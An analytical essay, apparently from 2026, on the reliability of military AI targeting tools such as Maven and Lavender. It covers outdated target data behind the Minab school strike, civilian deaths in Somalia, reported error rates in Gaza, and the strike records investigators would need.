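A model that takes its facts from a database can appear well calibrated while repeating the database's errors. Suppose a model labels sites as military or civilian, and testers check its answers against the same database. If it agrees with the database on 99 percent of sites and assigns each answer a confidence of 0.99, its calibration looks perfect. But if 5 percent of the entries are out of date, only about 94 percent of its answers are true. The test can't reveal this because the testers treat the outdated entries as correct.

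Testers could instead check what is really at each site, but an average may still hide the problem. In this invented example, the model gives every site a confidence of 0.95.

| Last check of the entry | Sites | Really military | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past year | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Longer ago | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

The model is calibrated overall at a confidence of 0.95, since 95 percent of the sites are military. But it is right only 59 percent of the time on the older entries, which account for 41 of the 50 errors. Temperature scaling would not help, because it changes a confidence of 0.95 by the same amount whether the entry is one month or ten years old.

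One solution is to make the confidence fall as the entry ages. If a share *r* of military sites becomes civilian each year, and *t* years have passed since the last check, then

confidence now = confidence at the last check × (1 − *r*)ᵗ

Suppose that *r* is 1 percent and that the last correct check gave a confidence of 0.99. After 13 years, about the time between the 2013 images of Minab and the strike, the confidence falls to 0.87. It would have fallen below a threshold of 0.90 after nine and a half years. The 1 percent rate is invented, but a force could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of old entries.

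Even a confidence score that accounts for the age of the intelligence doesn't identify which sites have changed, so someone still has to check recent evidence. We can't conclude from the Minab strike alone that Maven is badly calibrated, because a single error is compatible with a confidence of 0.60 or 0.99, and no public account includes the confidence Maven gave.

### The duty to verify

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion depends on what the attackers could have checked in the time they had. The school was a fixed building, the attackers chose the day the war began, and evidence of the school was easy to find. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

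Checking all the first day's targets would have been a large but feasible job. If one check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which 42 analysts could finish in one 12-hour shift. The New York Times reports that the two agencies responsible for target data and satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at combatant commands.

The commanders had limited time and reasonably gave priority to weapons that could hit US forces within hours. That justified checking the launchers first, but it didn't justify striking sites that nobody had rechecked. Unlike a mobile launcher, a naval base can't be moved, so postponing the attack on it by a day would probably have made little military difference. The warnings also make it harder to claim that nobody had reason for doubt. On the facts reported so far, there is a strong case that US forces failed in their duty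 to verify.

The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. That charge is harder to prove because the crime requires intent. A commander who honestly believed that the building was military may have broken the duty to verify without committing that crime. An investigator would need to know who saw which warning and how specific it was. A commander would learn much less from a warning that data on Iranian targets needed updating than from one that nobody had checked this building since 2013.

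A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the optional vetting step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more publicly available information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets.

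These changes address the right problem, since a public map could contradict an old database entry. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites have become civilian. An AI check that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag about 88 sites, of which 40 are real errors. Analysts could look at all 88 in a day. The check would still miss ten civilian sites, perhaps because nothing about them is online.

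But at Minab, officers had warnings and bypassed them. If nearly every Iranian entry carried a warning, the warnings did little to help officers identify the dangerous sites. A flag on 88 sites out of 1,000 is more informative, but an officer under pressure may still dismiss it. The change would be more dependable if a flag blocked the strike until someone added recent evidence, and if a second officer had to approve any exception. It is unclear from the accounts whether the change includes either requirement.

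Maven also can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst confirms that a flagged building is a school, somebody still has to update the database, or the next system that reads it will still find the building listed as a military site. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't remove targets on its own either. They have published no figures on how many outdated entries the new checks catch. Testers could measure this by including sites they have confirmed are now civilian, without telling the staff that those sites have been converted.

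### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

One strike can show how an error happened, but estimating a tool's effect requires many strikes. The most detailed public attempt is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept and Airwars published in November 2026. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

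| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

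The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 600 strikes in each period to reliably distinguish rates of 14 and 20 percent.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the earlier near-certainty standard for strikes there. Around the same time, officers lower in the chain of command were allowed to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the looser rules, without mentioning Maven. It also reported that civilian casualties rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the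 same month as Somalia, so the increases in those two countries are not evidence against Maven as the cause.

Poor intelligence on the ground could have made any strike more dangerous. A senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* said there was not enough intelligence to justify strikes.

The military and outside researchers also disagree about how many civilians the strikes killed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign, while US forces have confirmed five. US Africa Command reported that a strike on 2 August 2018 killed four "terrorists" and no civilians, and judged contrary claims not credible. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the same strike, including witnesses. If a tester used the military's figures to mark Maven's detections, nearly all of them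 would count as correct, but many more would count as wrong with Airwars' figures.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data also cannot show that Maven increased the harm per strike. It is more plausible that Maven helped raise the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but this is unproven too because the military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided.

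Shabibi also describes a case where Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

If Barakat is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and the error was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A test of Maven's accuracy would count this detection as a success, and high confidence in "vehicle" would have been well calibrated. But without the detection, the commander might never have ordered the attack.

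### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known error rate for targeting software comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

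They said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. For junior militants, an officer then often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

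The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal and military criteria.

The denial and the allegations both describe software that combines intelligence about suspected militants, but they differ over how officers used the results. Both accounts could be right, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip under pressure. But the 10 percent and 20-second figures come only from anonymous accounts published by one team. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the results of the sample and the review times.

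Even if the officers are right about the 10 percent, the share of people whom the army could lawfully attack may have been well below 90 percent. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries, so a person with such a link might have been a civil servant and not a fighter.

The size of the sample also matters. If staff found 30 errors in 300 names, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people out of 37,000. This range estimates how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

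The rate would also change with the minimum score, which Abraham's sources said the army sometimes lowered to get more targets. Suppose 90 percent of the people on a list of 10,000 are militants, and commanders add 10,000 people with lower scores, of whom 60 percent are militants. Only 75 percent of the people on the combined list would be militants, even if the original test was flawless. Staff would need a new sample each time they changed the minimum score.

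The 20-second check could catch few of these mistakes. If 3,700 names are wrong and a fifth of those belong to women, confirming that each target is a man would remove 740 and leave 2,960. The check could not catch a male relative of a militant, a man with the same name, or a man using a militant's old phone. The officers gave all three as examples of wrong identifications.

### Records an investigator would need

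Jessica Dorsey, a law professor quoted in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. Even a log that recorded only yes or no for each strike would have made the Somalia comparison more informative. Investigators need much more information than that to find out why a strike went wrong.

People judging reliability from actual strikes need the confidence the software gave, the model version and the minimum score in force at the time. For a language model, they also need the prompt, the documents it received and its complete answer, because running it again may produce a different one. The log should record when someone last confirmed each fact about the target and where the fact came from. The date on which someone copied an entry into Maven is not enough, because the fact could already have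 been ten years old.

The system should also save the reviewer's screen as it appeared, because once staff correct a database, investigators who open the same page will see "school" where the reviewer saw "naval facility". The log should record which images and reports the reviewer opened, how long the review took, which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them.

With these records, investigators could tell apart failures that look identical from outside.

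| What the log of a mistaken strike shows | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Confidence 0.99, entry last confirmed in 2013, no warning displayed | The software ignored the age of its data |
| The same entry with a clear warning, dismissed after eight seconds | Human review |
| Confidence 0.55, minimum score 0.50 | The choice of minimum score |
| Correct label "vehicle", no evidence about the people inside | The step from a detection to an enemy |
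| A recent image of a playground that nobody opened | The display, the workload or the reviewer |

The outcome is the hardest part to record. Assessors who check only whether the missile hit the intended building would count the Minab strike as a success. Investigators need to establish what the building was and who was in it, using sources other than those that led to the strike.

Finding out whom a strike killed can take a long time. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the US military took until late 2024 to acknowledge that one strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. The following July, a Pentagon report confirmed the death of one man. The log therefore has to stay open for years so that staff can add what they learn later.

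A force also has to keep these records for strikes that seem to have gone well. If it investigates only those that cause a scandal, it will miss the errors that journalists don't find. Suppose an office outside the command investigates 300 randomly chosen strikes each year, and one year finds that nine hit something other than the intended kind of target. The estimated error rate for that year's strikes would be about 3 percent, with a likely range of 1.6 to 5.6 percent. The office could also group the 300 strikes by the confidence recorded in the log, and check whether that confidence matched how often the software was right.
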